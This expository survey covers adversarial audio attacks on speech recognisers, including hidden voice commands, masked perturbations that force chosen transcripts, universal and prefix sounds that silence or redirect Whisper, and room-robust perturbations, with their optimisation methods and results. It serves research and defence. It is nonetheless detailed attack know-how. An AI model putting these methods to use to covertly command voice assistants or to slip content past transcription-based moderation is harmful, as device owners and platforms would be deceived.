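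An end-to-end recogniser replaces the separate models with one network that estimates P(W | X) directly. OpenAI's Whisper is the best-known example, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) says that most production systems use it. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech from the web, according to *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025). An encoder converts the sound's spectrogram into an internal representation, and a decoder writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based partly on the tokens it has already written. Whisper has no phoneme states or pronunciation dictionary, but like Sphinx it begins with a spectrogram on the Mel scale.

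### What the features leave out

Sphinx reduces every 160 new sound samples to 13 coefficients, so many different sounds must give nearly the same ones. Carlini and colleagues condense the calculation into one line:

MFCC(x) = C · log( B · |Ax|² )

Here x is a frame of sound, A the Fourier transform with some preparatory steps, B the sum over bands of the Mel scale, and C the cosine transform. Sphinx reduces 257 frequencies to 40 bands and then to 13 coefficients, which loses fine detail. The squaring also discards phase, the position of each wave's crests in time. Whisper's spectrogram has no phase either.

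A recogniser that discards the phase and uses only the strength of each frequency gets the same input from a frame and its reverse. Suppose a frame has four samples, 5, 2, 1 and 3. To find the strength of the wave that completes one cycle in the frame, the transform multiplies the samples by a cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) and by a sine (0, 1, 0, −1) and adds up each set of products. The cosine gives 5 − 1 = 4 and the sine gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the strength is √(4² + 1²) = √17, or about 4.1. For the reversed frame, 3, 1, 2, 5, the cosine gives 3 − 2 = 1 and the sine gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the strength is again √17. The strengths of the other frequencies also stay the same when the frame is reversed.

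This match is exact only if the recogniser treats precisely these four samples as one frame. Real frames overlap, so reversed stretches can't line up with all of them, and the features are only similar.

### Rebuilding speech from its features

In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) exploited this loss of information on a phone. (The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for its activation phrase, "OK Google".) They computed the coefficients of an ordinary spoken command coarsely, keeping little more than the recogniser needed, and then reversed the calculation to produce a sound. The reconstruction cannot recover the lost detail and adds noise in its place. The attacker needs to know only that the recogniser uses features of this kind, not how it works inside, and can test candidate sounds on a copy of the system before the attack.

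The researchers prepared five commands: the activation phrase, one to make a phone call, one to send a text message and two to open websites. They played them to a Samsung Galaxy S4 from loudspeakers about 30 centimetres away, in a quiet room with about 50 dB of background noise. All the selected commands worked, but they were the best candidates rather than typical ones. Two of the researchers had each listened to around 500 candidates to choose 105, and had then favoured those that paid listeners found hardest to understand.

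The listeners worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and wrote down what they heard. More than 95% understood the normal "OK Google" perfectly. For the altered version, they wrote such things as "cookie coo coo", "I can't go back" and "Hockey cocoa", though a few got it right. Vaidya and colleagues count how many phonemes have to change to turn a listener's answer into the command, and divide by the command's length. The median was 0 for the normal phrase and 1 for the altered one, which means that the typical answer needed as many changes as the command has phonemes. (The paper equates this with two phonemes, but "OK Google" has eight, so the calculation may have counted words.)

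Longer commands were harder to disguise, and many listeners wrote down most of the digits of an altered phone number. More listeners could guess "facebook.com" than the less familiar "xkcd.com".

Carlini and colleagues, whose team included four of the same researchers, repeated this black-box attack under harder conditions. In a conference room, they played the commands through loudspeakers about three metres from a Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both running Google's assistant. Ceiling loudspeakers played background recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause. At the phones, the commands measured about 88 dB and the background noise 73 dB. The table shows how often the phones and the Mechanical Turk listeners understood each command. Each phone figure comes from 40 trials, and each listener figure from 260 to 456 transcriptions.

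| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, altered | Listeners, normal | Listeners, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" clearly succeeded. An attacker also needs a command to follow it, and "OK Google" followed by "turn on airplane mode" would work about 43% of the time if the phone's chances of recognising the two are independent. The phones stopped recognising speech altogether when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or the command was less than 5 dB louder than the background noise.

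The attack on "call 911" failed because listeners understood the altered version better than the normal one. The researchers had chosen the sample themselves and thought it unintelligible. They suggest that listeners recognised the phrase because Americans know it so well, and that an attacker should test candidate samples on several rounds of strangers.

The figures for listeners also depend on how strictly one defines understanding. Four of the researchers judged whether each transcription had the same meaning as the command, without knowing whether the listener had heard the normal or altered version. By that standard, 24% of listeners understood the altered version of "turn on airplane mode". But 47% got at least half of its phonemes right, which might be enough to make someone suspicious.

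### A command built for one recogniser

In their white-box attack, Carlini and colleagues used full knowledge of Sphinx. At first they used gradient descent to find a sound with the same coefficients as a spoken command, and the result was no harder to understand than before. They then stopped imitating a recording. Sphinx needs to pass through the right sequence of states, and many sounds that nobody would ever speak can produce that sequence. The improved attack builds such a sound frame by frame:

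1. Convert the command into phonemes, and the phonemes into Sphinx's states.
2. For the next state, calculate which 13 coefficients would make Sphinx most confident that it is hearing that state, given the frames already built.
3. Use gradient descent to find sound samples with those coefficients. Frames overlap, so the first 250 of the frame's 410 samples are already fixed and the search can choose only the other 160.
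4. Repeat until the command is complete.

The attack also makes each phoneme as short as possible. In normal speech a phoneme lasts for about a dozen frames, but the researchers aimed for four and added more only where Sphinx failed to recognise a word. The number of times a state repeats has little effect on Sphinx's recognition, whereas people rely on the length of sounds to understand speech.

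When the researchers fed the sound to Sphinx as a file, it recognised over 90% of the phrases. It recognised none of them through a loudspeaker, because the search had produced sudden spikes that a loudspeaker's membrane can't move fast enough to reproduce. Adding a penalty for such spikes wasn't enough, so the researchers put the loudspeaker and microphone into the search itself. The program played each frame, recorded it, measured how far the coefficients had shifted and corrected its target, repeating this 50 times per frame. Making one command of about a second, "okay google, take a picture", took 32 hours.

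Sphinx recognised this command in 82 of 100 plays, with the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker and almost no background noise. Only one of listeners' 377 transcriptions of the white-box commands had the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for normal speech. Three quarters of the white-box transcriptions didn't contain a single correct word. In a second test, the researchers placed the noise between two phrases spoken by a person. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most apparently did not take it for speech.

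The white-box attack therefore hid its commands far better than the black-box one, but it was tested over the air with only one command, in a quiet room, at a sixth of the distance used for the black-box attack. The search had also adapted the sound to one loudspeaker.

### Changing the sound without knowing the model

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, wanted an attack that works on any recogniser and through any loudspeaker. They started from a normal recording and altered it in four ways, alone or in combination:

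- They cut the sound into short windows and reversed each one.
- They gave the waves in each window random phases but kept their strengths.
- They added high tones, above the range that recognisers keep, which can distract listeners from the speech or even hurt their ears.
- They sped up the recording, which people find harder to follow.

The attacker tries these changes at various strengths and keeps the most distorted version that the recogniser still transcribes correctly. Making a version takes a fraction of a second, and the researchers needed fewer than ten queries to find one that worked on a proprietary system.

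The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them proprietary. Ten were speech recognisers, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The other two, both from Microsoft, identify people by their voices. The researchers report a success rate of 100%, meaning that for every phrase they tried on every model, at least one altered version worked. This isn't comparable with Carlini and colleagues' percentages, which are based on repeated plays of a chosen sample. The voice-identification models accepted the altered recordings, but the attacker needs a recording of the victim that the model would accept unaltered.

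Abdullah and colleagues left out activation phrases. Each assistant is specially tuned to recognise its own phrase, so it tolerates more distortion in that phrase than in ordinary commands, and including these phrases would have made the attack look more effective. This may also be why "OK Google" gave the best result in both earlier studies.

For the over-the-air test, the researchers played their most distorted samples to a microphone one foot (30 centimetres) away and sent the recordings to seven recognisers. Six were tested on four phrases each and got 20 of the 24 right. One of these six, a neural version of the open-source recogniser Kaldi, failed on every sample at first and got all four right only after the researchers chose less distorted ones. The seventh, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, transcribed all 15 of its samples correctly. The recognisers received recordings, so the test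 doesn't show that an assistant in someone's home would have carried out the commands.

Abdullah and colleagues criticise "Hidden Voice Commands" for requiring white-box knowledge and 32 hours of computing. They are right about the paper's attack on Sphinx, but they ignore its black-box attack, which worked on Google's recogniser without either. Their own advance is a faster attack that works on more systems.

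Their claim that people can't understand the result has much less support, because they ran no listening test. They argue that a small study would produce only anecdotes and that a Mechanical Turk study could not control for age, first language, hearing or equipment. Instead they rely on general findings about hearing, such as the finding that people perceive broken, irregular sound as noise.

Research on reversed speech makes this argument doubtful. Ng and Lee (2021), in *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition*, cite experiments in which people understood over 90% of speech when each reversed window was shorter than 50 milliseconds. Abdullah and colleagues' most distorted samples used windows of a few milliseconds or less, and Ng and Lee note that windows under 20 milliseconds have hardly been studied, so nobody had established whether people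 understand speech altered this way. Ng and Lee also found that their recognisers made more errors with 5-millisecond windows than with windows of 10 or 20 milliseconds. Very short reversals therefore do disturb the features, but an attacker who can try many versions needs only one that the recogniser still transcribes correctly.

Both black-box methods require someone to adjust the settings by hand for each phrase and recogniser. Wu and colleagues automated this with a method that adjusts a sound until its coefficients match those of the spoken command. They report that their files fooled five commercial services every time. Neural recognisers were evidently still vulnerable to such attacks in 2023.

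These results don't establish how Whisper would respond to such commands. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that Whisper outputs sentences even for recordings that contain no speech. This shows that it readily turns noise into words, but an attacker needs it to output particular words.

The speech detector in front of a recogniser may matter as much as the model. Abdullah and colleagues ran 36 of their samples through a standard detector, which found speech in all of them. Current systems can be stricter. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a version of Whisper behind a speech detector had an error rate of 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispers, mostly because it left words out. Whispering resembles noise more than ordinary speech does, so such a detector might also discard a hidden command, though the study didn't test hidden commands.

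### Noise that people notice

People who can't understand a hidden voice command can still hear it. The commands in Carlini and colleagues' phone tests were far louder than conversation, and a sudden hiss at that volume would make most people look up. They might then see their phone light up or hear it answer. Vaidya and colleagues argue that unexplained electronic noises are common even in quiet offices and that people almost always ignore them, but they did not test this. The later studies didn't either, since they measured whether listeners understood the noise, not whether it alarmed them.

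In some ways, the listening tests made the commands easier to understand than they would be in a real attack. Listeners were told that the recordings contained human speech, could replay them, and earned a bonus for correct answers. Someone who hears the noise in a lift, for example, hears it only once and isn't expecting words.

But that person may have clues that the paid listeners lacked. Distorted speech becomes much clearer to someone who knows what it says. Abdullah and colleagues warn that listeners who know the text of their sample recordings will understand them at once, so their page of samples leaves it out. A phone that answers "calling 911" reveals the command, and the owner may then recognise the words in the noise, or at least cancel the call. Vaidya and colleagues suggest drowning out the phone's answer with more noise, which would make the attack even more conspicuous.

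The same effect makes it hard for attackers to judge their own work, because they always know the text. Software is not affected, and Carlini and colleagues also built a detector that identifies altered commands by their sound.

Most later attacks tried to avoid the strange noise, either by hiding the command in an ordinary recording such as a song or by sending it at frequencies people can't hear. *Hearing Without Noticing* argues that earlier attacks hidden in music were still not stealthy enough when played in real rooms, so its method matches the music to the command and takes into account what listeners pay attention to.

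## Recordings altered so that a machine transcribes other words

An attacker can avoid the strange noise of a hidden voice command by starting with an ordinary recording, such as a voice message or a song, and adding a perturbation that changes the machine's transcript but not the words a listener hears.

### Why a sentence is harder to change than a label

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a speech recogniser produces a whole sentence. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, divides each second of sound into 50 frames. For each frame, it estimates the probabilities of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, the space and a special blank. One second therefore allows 28⁵⁰, or about 10⁷², possible sequences. The attacker needs to get many of these symbols right at once. If a target sentence depended on 100 symbols, each with an independent 99% chance of being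 right, the whole sentence would be right only 37% of the time.

A recording doesn't mark where one letter ends and the next begins, so the attacker must also choose which frames should produce which letters. A poor choice requires a louder perturbation. According to Carlini and Wagner, the best earlier targeted attack, Houdini, could only make the system transcribe phrases that sounded like the original.

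### Connectionist temporal classification

DeepSpeech deals with the unknown timing through connectionist temporal classification (CTC). This method lets developers train a network on recordings and their transcripts without marking when the speaker said each letter. The network chooses a symbol for every frame, and two rules turn the symbols into text: merge neighbouring symbols that are the same, then delete the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, eight frames might read

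hheel-lo

Merging repeated letters gives "hel-lo", and deleting the blank gives "hello". Without the blank, the two l's would have merged into one. A recording of a slower speaker might give "hhheeell-lloo", which reduces to the same word. Each of these frame-by-frame spellings is an alignment of "hello".

The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its alignments. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the network gives the blank a probability of 0.6 and the letter "a" 0.4. Three alignments reduce to "a": "aa" with probability 0.16, "a-" with 0.24 and "-a" with 0.24, for a total of 0.64. The empty text has only one alignment, "--", with probability 0.36. The text "a" is therefore more likely than the empty text, even though "--" is the most likely single alignment.

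A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame, so it would output nothing here. A beam-search decoder follows several alignments at once and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same text, so it would output "a".

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of a text's probability. Developers train the network to lower this loss for the correct transcript, and the attacker changes the sound to lower it for the target text.

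### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner search for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), while the peak of δ stays at or below τ

Here x is the recording, t is the target phrase, and τ is the limit on the perturbation's loudness, in decibels relative to the peak of x. The first term keeps the perturbation quiet, the second moves the transcription towards t, and c sets the balance between them. The program lowers τ after each success. It adjusts all the samples together, whereas the white-box attack on Sphinx built its sound one frame at a time.

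The researchers took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong phrases at random for each. The attack succeeded for all 1,000 combinations. Computing one altered recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when ten were computed at once.

They then refined the loss. If the target is "ABCD" and DeepSpeech already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but the CTC loss also rewards making the "A" more certain. The refined loss for each frame is

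max( highest probability of any other symbol − probability of the wanted symbol, 0 )

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that would reward the wrong symbol. If the wanted symbol has probability 0.2 and another has 0.6, the frame adds 0.4 to the loss. Once the wanted symbol is the most probable, the frame adds nothing, and the search can make the perturbation quieter there.

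This loss needs a fixed alignment, so the researchers used the one produced by the first version of the attack. They also gave each symbol its own weight instead of the single c, so one difficult letter no longer made the whole perturbation louder. The average perturbation fell from −31 to −38 dB, less than half its earlier amplitude. However, the refined examples are reliable only against a greedy decoder. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original words but did not match it.

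Other targets needed louder or quieter perturbations:

| Task | Average perturbation |
|---|---|
| Random phrase, first version | −31 dB |
| Random phrase, refined for greedy decoding | −38 dB |
| 50 characters for every second of sound | −18 dB |
| Phrase hidden in classical music | −20 dB |
| Empty transcript | below −45 dB |

DeepSpeech can output at most fifty characters a second because it chooses one symbol per frame. Silence is the easiest target, since the attack only has to suppress letters. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings are easier to alter than short ones. In a long recording, the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target instead of having to create new letters. Each additional letter in the target increased the distortion by about 0.1 dB.

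The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues could cause misspellings but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first, then levelled off well before the transcription matched the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner conclude that speech recognisers behave less linearly than image classifiers, so linearity explains adversarial audio less well than adversarial images.

The examples were also fragile. Random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech destroyed the target phrase. Examples built to survive such noise needed a perturbation about 10 dB louder, and those built to survive MP3 compression needed one about 15 dB louder. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker, so the attack was limited to recordings that reach the recogniser as files.

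### Hiding one sound under another

Carlini and Wagner's decibel limit doesn't account for how people hear. In auditory masking, a louder sound makes a quieter one inaudible when the two are close in pitch or time. For example, a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz raises the hearing threshold at nearby frequencies, so listeners can't hear a faint tone slightly higher or lower. MP3 compression saves space by discarding sounds below this masking threshold, and an attacker can keep the perturbation below the same threshold.

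Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did this to Kaldi. Their attack has three parts:

1. Use forced alignment, a standard routine in Kaldi, to find the timing of the target phrase that best fits the sounds already in the recording.
2. Calculate the masking threshold of the original for each moment and frequency, with the model of hearing used in MP3.
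3. Adjust the sound by gradient descent, and scale down the change at each frequency according to how much room remains below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB and the perturbation there has reached 30 dB, which leaves 10 dB of room. If the perturbation rises to 45 dB, it is over the threshold and the search stops adding to it. A setting called λ allows some excess, so with λ = 20 dB, a perturbation at 45 dB would still have 15 dB of room.

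The researchers measured the effect of each part on 70 recordings by comparing the transcripts with the target phrase. The word error rate is the number of inserted, missing and wrong words divided by the number of words in the target phrase, so a low rate means a successful attack. Without masking thresholds the rate was 1.43%, but the noise was clearly audible. Thresholds with λ = 20 dB made the noise quieter but raised the rate to 64.29%. Forced alignment improved the timing, which lowered the rate to 36.43% and reduced the audible noise further.

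The abstract's success rate of "up to 98%" matches a more generous test, in which the program could run for up to 5,000 steps and stopped as soon as the transcription matched the target exactly. It succeeded on 98 of 100 speech recordings with λ = 40 dB, which lets the perturbation go far above the masking threshold. The lowest result was 91 of 100, for music with no excess over the threshold allowed. Calculating 500 steps for a ten-second recording took less than two minutes on an ordinary six-core processor.

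Schönherr and colleagues had 22 people listen through headphones in a soundproof room and write down what they heard. The listeners understood the altered recordings about as well as the originals, with word error rates of 12.61% and 12.59%, and none of them picked up the hidden text. In a separate test, 27 listeners rated altered versions against the original. They clearly preferred versions made with masking thresholds to versions made without them, but usually rated the original higher still, so people could usually hear the perturbation when they had the original for comparison. Only one of the nine recordings, of twittering birds, often got ratings close to the original's.

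### Two stages, and a stricter listening test

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied masking to Lingvo, a Google recogniser in which a single network turns the spectrum into text. They put the masking threshold into the loss:

loss = network loss + α × average of max( p − θ, 0 )

The network loss falls as the transcript approaches the target. At each frequency, p is the strength of the perturbation and θ is the masking threshold, both in decibels. A frequency where p is 46 and θ is 40 adds 6 to the sum. One where p is 50 and θ is 55 adds nothing, even though the perturbation is stronger there.

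The search failed when it started with both terms, because it is hard to fool the network while also pushing a large perturbation below the threshold. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages. In the first, α is zero and the program looks for a small perturbation that makes Lingvo output the target, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. In the second, the program removes the limit on amplitude and adds the masking term with a small α. It raises α every 20 steps if Lingvo still outputs the target, and lowers it every 50 steps if Lingvo does not. The perturbation can become louder in this stage, as long as the original recording masks the added sound.

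The method was tested on 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, with a different sentence of about the same length as the target for each clip. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered clips as their target sentences, but transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without error.

The listening study had 80 participants from Mechanical Turk, and each took part in one of three experiments. The table compares the masked examples with unaltered clips and with examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

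| Question to the listener | Unaltered clip | Masked example | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of two clips is more natural? (chose the original over the altered clip) | – | 66% | 82% |
| Is this clip identical to the original? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The noise question is closest to a real attack, because a victim hears only the altered recording. On that question, the small difference between 19% and 23% could be chance. When listeners had both versions, they did better than the 50% expected from guessing, and they improved slightly over their 20 comparisons. Masking thus hides the perturbation from someone who hears the clip once, though a careful listener with the original can sometimes find it.

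Qin and colleagues tested whether the masked examples would work through the air, but only in simulated rooms, where a program added a room's echoes. The masked examples never succeeded. A version optimised for many simulated rooms succeeded about half of the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for unaltered clips.

### Causing errors and forcing a sentence

Many later studies attack Whisper. Their results are easy to misread because some attacks only try to cause errors in the transcript, while others try to force a chosen one. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) did both to the same models. They used PGD to cause errors in 75 recordings, and a modified Carlini and Wagner attack to make the models transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

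The first token of Whisper's output was especially hard to change, so Olivier and Raj gave it twice the weight of the other tokens in the loss.

| Whisper model | Word errors, unaltered | Word errors, white noise | Word errors, PGD | Recordings that gave the chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82.3% |
| small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% |
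| large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82.4% |

The PGD perturbation had one ten-thousandth of the speech's energy (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB), yet it did slightly more damage than white noise as strong as the speech. Whisper's tolerance of ordinary noise therefore offers little protection against a designed perturbation.

The last two columns can't be compared. The PGD column counts wrong words, whereas the last one counts recordings whose whole transcript matched the target. An attack that garbled every third word would score about 33% in the PGD column and zero in the last. As Olivier and Raj stress, forcing a particular sentence is much harder than causing errors, because any wrong words count as errors.

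Seventeen recordings is also a very small sample, and the gap between 52.9% and 82.4% is a difference of five recordings, nine versus 14. Olivier and Raj say that they counted a forced sentence as a success only if the signal-to-noise ratio was above 30 dB, but they report averages of 29.5 dB for the medium model and 26.6 dB for the large one, so the added noise in some successes must have been louder than their rule allowed.

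Whisper's multilingual models also have a weakness that DeepSpeech didn't, because they detect the language before they transcribe. A perturbation that made the medium model misidentify the language pushed its word error rate for Armenian and Lithuanian above 100%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. Languages with more training data, such as Italian, were affected less. The output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true language and the false one.

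### One perturbation for any speech

All the attacks above, except a variant of the language attack, require the complete recording in advance and a separate search for each recording. A universal perturbation requires neither. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, adapted the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to DeepSpeech and built the perturbation from 5,000 recordings.

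They counted a transcript as spoiled when its character error rate exceeded 0.5, meaning that inserted, missing and wrong characters totalled more than half the length of the original transcript. "Test sentence" has 13 characters, so one wrong character gives a rate of only 0.08, and an attack needs at least seven such errors to succeed.

A single perturbation about nine seconds long, cut or padded to the length of each recording, spoiled the transcripts of 89.06% of new recordings at an average of −32 dB and 56.13% at −42 dB. Random noise of the same amplitude had much less effect.

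The same perturbations also caused errors in a recogniser built on a different network, WaveNet. They spoiled 42.05% of its transcripts at −32 dB and 63.28% at −30 dB. Abdullah and colleagues found that examples made with gradients almost never transfer between speech recognisers, which seems to conflict with this result, but a perturbation transfers more easily when any error counts as a success. Neekhara and colleagues give no random-noise results for WaveNet, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the design of the perturbation.

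*DUAP* (2026) presents a universal perturbation computed on one of the Whisper models. The paper still counts an attack on a speech recogniser as successful if the character error rate is 0.5 or more.

### A short sound that silences Whisper

A perturbation that covers the whole recording is awkward to add to live speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead added a 0.64-second sound before the speech and left the speech unchanged.

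Whisper stops transcribing when it produces a special token that marks the end of the text. This token is in its vocabulary but does not correspond to any spoken sound. The researchers used gradients to design a sound that maximizes the probability of Whisper producing this token first, which leaves the transcript empty. They trained the sound on many recordings at once so that it would work whatever the speaker said next.

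For each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, one such sound produced an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of new LibriSpeech recordings. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The success rate was at least 92% on talks, television programmes and short recordings by volunteers, which the researchers had not used in training. Most failures were on long recordings, and even then Whisper left out much of the speech.

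These rates are high partly because the target is simple. Carlini and Wagner had already found it easier to make a recogniser output silence than a phrase, and the attack on Whisper has to change only one decision, because Whisper stops transcribing once it outputs the end token. The rates are not evidence that a short sound could make Whisper write a chosen sentence just as easily.

A sound is unlikely to work on a model that the attacker did not train it on. Even on the same model, it did not always work when the model was translating speech instead of transcribing it. When the task was translating French, the sound silenced the tiny model 99.9% of the time but the medium model only 10.5%.

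Raina and colleagues limited the sound's amplitude to 2% of full scale and argue that people will hardly notice something so short and quiet. They expect it to sound like static. But it plays before the speech, so the louder voice doesn't mask it. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) confirms that the attack works and reports that, for the smaller models, the sound can be made less audible while keeping most of its effect.

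Someone could put the sound at the start of a hateful video so that moderation software that relies on Whisper's transcript doesn't flag it. A speaker could also use the sound to keep others from automatically transcribing a private conversation.

### From silence to chosen words

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner asked whether a single perturbation could make a recogniser transcribe any recording as a chosen phrase. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) claim to have done this with a sound of about one second placed before the speech. They tested it on 13 open-source recognisers, including CTC systems and systems like Whisper, and used separate sounds for three aims.

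In the first mode, the recogniser writes a cue chosen by the attacker and then continues with the speaker's real words. This succeeded 97.6% of the time on files. In the second, the attacker's text replaces the whole transcript, whatever the speaker says. This succeeded 93.4% of the time. The third mode only causes errors. It produced a word error rate of 118%, which can't be compared with the two success rates.

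The 93.4% result is the most striking because the attack produces a chosen text from speech that the attacker has never heard. It comes from a preprint of October 2026 and needs independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues shape the added sound to resemble something familiar, such as a notification tone or a car horn, so that people hear it but have no reason to be suspicious.

### Predicting what the speaker will say

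A universal sound is the same whatever the speaker says, which limits how well it can fit any particular sentence. An attacker of live speech can't know what the speaker will say next, but can guess the words and tailor a perturbation to them. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make these guesses in *Hearing the Unspoken*.

Their program transcribes the first one to four seconds of a sentence. Llama 3 8B, an open language model, predicts how the sentence will continue. A second network uses the audio so far, its transcript and the predicted text to generate a three-second perturbation for the next part of the speech. The researchers aimed only to cause transcription errors, and they tested the attack on recorded files.

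The attack targeted Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that uses CTC, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, which allows a perturbation with ten times the amplitude of Olivier and Raj's at 40 dB. After one second of listening, it raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%, about three times the rate that an earlier method using sound alone achieved.

However, that result assumes that the perturbation is ready the instant the program stops listening. By Xie and colleagues' own measurement, the program takes 0.6 seconds on average. They also tested delays of half a second and one second, and the picture changes when their results are averaged over the four listening times:

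| Delay | With predicted words | Same network, sound only | One universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.2% |

With a realistic delay, the text added only two or three percentage points to the word error rate.

The benefit probably doesn't come from correct predictions either. When the researchers replaced the language model's guess with a transcript of what the speaker actually said next, the attack did worse at most settings, and they accept that the guess doesn't need to match the speech. Their attack without delay even beat a PGD attack that had the full recording, which they take as evidence that text helps. But an attacker with the full recording could in principle find any perturbation that the network generates, so this PGD search probably stopped well short of the best one.

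The perturbations partly transferred to HuBERT, a recogniser similar to Wav2Vec 2.0, raising its word error rate to as much as 19%. They had almost no effect on Whisper's small model, whose rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Whisper is no safer than other recognisers from an attacker who has its gradients, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes it as highly vulnerable. But Xie and colleagues would probably have to train their generator on Whisper itself to attack it.

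## Altered sound in a room and against commercial services

Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings fooled DeepSpeech as files but stopped working when a loudspeaker played them. An attack on a voice assistant in someone's home has to work after the sound has passed through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, and the attacker usually doesn't know the assistant's model. Researchers have overcome both problems, mostly with perturbations that people can hear.

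### What a room does to a perturbation

Loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies and remove others, along with any part of the perturbation at those frequencies. The room adds echoes. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so an echo that travels a metre farther than the direct sound arrives about three milliseconds after it, or 47 samples at 16,000 samples a second. The microphone also picks up background noise, and the electronics add more.

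A room impulse response, written h, describes the echoes. It is the list of values that a microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. Each sample of a recording acts like a small click with its own trail of echoes, and the microphone receives the sum of the trails:

received(n) = Σ h(k) · x(n − k)

The sum runs over all delays k, and engineers call the operation convolution. Suppose h is 1, 0, 0.5, which means the direct sound arrives at full strength and one echo follows two samples later at half strength. A perturbation of 4, −2, −4, 2 then reaches the microphone as 4, −2, −2, 1, −2, 1. The echo has halved the third and fourth values and added two more at the end. People can still understand ordinary speech after such changes, and recognisers can still transcribe it, but the fine pattern of a perturbation may no longer produce the target phrase.

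An attacker rarely knows h, because it depends on the room's size, walls and furniture and on where the loudspeaker and microphone stand. The usual solution comes from research on images. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle, because they had optimised its surface over many simulated views at once. For sound, the attacker replaces the views with rooms and looks for the δ that minimises

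average of loss( h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t ) + c · ‖δ‖

Here ∗ stands for convolution, w is random noise, t is the target phrase, and the average runs over many impulse responses. Convolution only multiplies and adds, so the gradient passes through it back to the samples of δ.

### From half a metre to unmeasured rooms

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) used 615 impulse responses from research databases. They also kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, so that the equipment would not filter it out, and added random noise during the search. They hid three phrases ("hello world", "open the door" and "ok google") in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a song by Owl City. In a meeting room, they played the clips to a microphone half a metre away and gave the recordings to DeepSpeech.

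For each of the six combinations of clip and phrase, the researchers found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target in all ten plays. It also worked in all ten when they broadcast it to a portable radio in the same room. But these were the best of many versions. For one combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. A version that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of working in all ten plays, so some may have done so by luck. Choosing versions by playing them in the room also favours ones that suit that room.

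The success rate depended on how loud the perturbation was. Yakura and Sakuma measured loudness with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 0 dB when the music and the perturbation have equal power. The versions that never failed ranged from 13.4 dB for "open the door" in the Owl City song to 0.2 dB for "ok google" in the Bach. If success in half of the plays was enough, the perturbation could be quieter in every case, for example 4.2 dB for "ok google" in the Bach.

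None of the three techniques worked alone. Simulating rooms also made the perturbation quieter. With only the frequency limit and the noise, "hello world" in the Bach needed a perturbation stronger than the music (a music-to-perturbation ratio of −4.2 dB). Adding the impulse responses raised the ratio to 9.3 dB, so the perturbation needed about 1/22 of the power.

Twenty-five people listened to each clip, and between 32% and 56% of them heard something abnormal. They compared it to fuzzy music or a bad phone connection. None heard the target phrase, and when they chose from a list of eight phrases, at most two of the 25 picked the right one.

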